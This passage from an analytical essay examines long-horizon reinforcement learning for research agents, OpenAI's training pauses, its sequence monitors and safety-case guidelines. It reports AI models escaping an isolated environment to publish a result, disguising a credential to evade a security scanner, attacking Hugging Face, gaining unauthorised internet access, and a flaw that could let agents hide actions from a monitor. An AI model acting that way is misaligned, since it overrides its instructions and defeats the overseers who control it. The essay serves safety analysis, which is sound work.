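Liu and colleagues also had a problem with idle machines. Most attempts reached the time limit together, so the machines that ran them sat idle while the judge worked through a long queue. The researchers filled this time by starting new attempts and carrying unfinished ones into the next round. This saves time, but the beginning of a carried-over attempt comes from an older version of the model than the end.

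A single score is also a poor guide to what went right or wrong in a long attempt. After imitation, the *KLong* model took an average of 733 turns per paper. A low score might be due to a misreading of the paper on turn 10 or a crash on turn 700.

*Long-MDR* (2026) reports similar problems in training agents to research questions over 75 or more turns of tool use. Early in training, the model wasted much of each long attempt. Later, progress could stall because it had stopped trying different actions. The remedy was to start by having the model learn from a teacher model, lengthen its attempts gradually and intervene when its actions became too uniform.

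Both methods start with shorter episodes and lengthen them once the model can use the extra time. The cost therefore seems to delay long-horizon training more than prevent it.

### Why the final result is attractive

Training on final results can raise scores, as it did on PaperBench. It also works without developers knowing which intermediate steps are good. This is a considerable advantage in research, where even experts disagree about what to try next.

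A model that can manage a long project also needs less surrounding software. As its models improved, Anthropic stopped resetting their context and later stopped dividing the work into features, though it didn't show that long-horizon training was the reason. Such a model can also make some decisions that would otherwise wait for a person, and those delays matter more as the rest of the work gets faster.

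Ought predicted in 2022 that developers would be drawn to end-to-end training, in which the final result shapes every part of a system. It argued that both outcome-based and process-based systems are hard to abandon once developers have built around them, but that outcome-based systems are much harder to abandon.

One reason is that it is easier to start rewarding a system for its final result than to go back to judging each step. Suppose a research system has a planner that writes instructions for a coder. Its developers can start rewarding both for the final result without redesigning either. The planner may then learn a shorthand that only this coder can interpret, in which case scores go up but a reviewer can no longer judge the plans. To go back to judging each step, the developers would have to retrain both parts and probably accept lower scores for a while.

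Events since 2022 partly fit Ought's prediction. OpenAI now trains models for long-running work, and academic researchers lengthen episodes as far as their resources allow. But imitation produced most of the gain in *KLong* and all of it in the experiment by Zou and colleagues. OpenAI's documents don't show how much of its training depends on final results.

### Persistence as a safety problem

The persistence that made OpenAI's long-running model useful also led it to ignore restrictions. In one case, it escaped its isolated environment to publish a result it had been told to post only internally. In another, it disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner.

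OpenAI concluded that checking single actions was no longer enough, since each can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. An overseer who approves steps one at a time, as in MONA, could miss such a sequence too. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. It then tested the new safeguards on a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. They caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low-severity. The company later restored limited access.

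These incidents fit Ajeya Cotra's view of long projects, but they don't show that long-horizon training caused the behaviour. Earlier models gave up sooner, but they may have been less capable of escaping, and OpenAI describes no equally capable model trained only on short jobs for comparison. The model also openly explained that it was avoiding the scanner and was still trying to complete its task, so it showed no sign of a hidden goal. Part of the remedy was more training on long attempts, to help the model remember its instructions.

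### Whether the training pauses have ended

OpenAI later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It did so after its agents attacked Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that its next model might have critical hacking abilities. When the company announced the pause in August, its largest planned run was still on hold.

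The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that reinforcement learning resumed on 1 October. Before resuming, OpenAI tightened its security and blocked internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

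Both of OpenAI's pauses have therefore ended. Anthropic announced in August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, but it is unclear whether all of them are running again. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of new models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents.

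OpenAI's pauses were mainly about containing agents and monitoring what they did. The pauses are weak evidence that the company considers long episodes dangerous in themselves, since an agent can also escape a badly secured environment during a short job.

In August, OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring a model added 20% to the computing needed to run it. Dividing a project into short jobs wouldn't avoid this extra computing if the agents produced as much text in total, because the monitor inspects every token.

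### Safety cases for training runs

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about a system's risks. Developers of aircraft and nuclear power stations already use them. OpenAI treats full safety cases for AI as a goal to work towards, because models behave in new ways as they become more capable.

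The guidelines cover how developers train models, isolate them and monitor their actions. The Indian Express reports that, under the guidelines, developers should fix training tasks that reward cheating, track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and keep records that nobody can alter.

According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, another member of staff must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Each senior reviewer, including the chief scientist, can veto the run. Training also stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

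A safety case for long-horizon training should also state the feedback horizon, meaning how long after an action the reward can arrive. A reviewer could then ask what a model might gain by preparing for a reward that is hours or days away, and whether the monitor keeps enough history to detect that preparation.

By November, OpenAI had started using safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the new requirements slow the release of models, and advises against live internet access during frontier training. These are substantial changes, but outsiders can't yet confirm how well they work. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the reviewers it had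 fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

### What a developer would lose by abstaining

The published experiments don't show that developers have to use long-horizon training to automate research. In *KLong*, stopping after the two-hour stage would have lowered the model's score by about 8%, from 62.6 to 57.3. More training with the two-hour limit might have recovered some of that difference.

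A developer that avoided long-horizon training could still run projects for weeks by using search loops and shared notes. It could train its models on short jobs and on judgements about finished projects. The models would probably be worse at planning and recovering from setbacks over long stretches, so the developer would need more software and human direction to compensate. The disadvantage might be greatest for the orchestrator, which MIRA's developers trained on whole projects.

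Avoiding long-horizon training is easier for some developers than for others. *KLong* used attempts by stronger models, as did Zou and colleagues, and the companies behind those models may have trained them on long tasks. A smaller developer can therefore benefit from other companies' long-horizon training without doing its own, but a company that already has the best model has no stronger one to imitate.

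Competition makes it even harder for developers to abstain from training on long tasks. InfoCom reports that OpenAI described its pause as damaging to its competitive position and said it couldn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The company wants shared standards so that careful developers don't fall behind. OpenAI's pauses show that a leading developer can stop training when it considers the risk serious enough, but an 11-day pause is a much smaller sacrifice than permanently giving up a training method.

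Long-horizon training is therefore better described as a choice made under competitive pressure than as a technical necessity. An agreement among companies to limit the feedback horizon would relieve some of that pressure but would be hard to enforce. OpenAI has published figures on how well its models predict text, which could serve as a common measure of progress, but InfoCom notes that outsiders can't verify even those because they come from the company's internal code.

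To verify a feedback horizon, an auditor would have to inspect the code that calculates rewards and find out how the developers chose any records the model was trained to imitate. OpenAI's guidelines may make this possible because, according to 卜, they require the company to give auditors enough access to verify the claims in a safety case.
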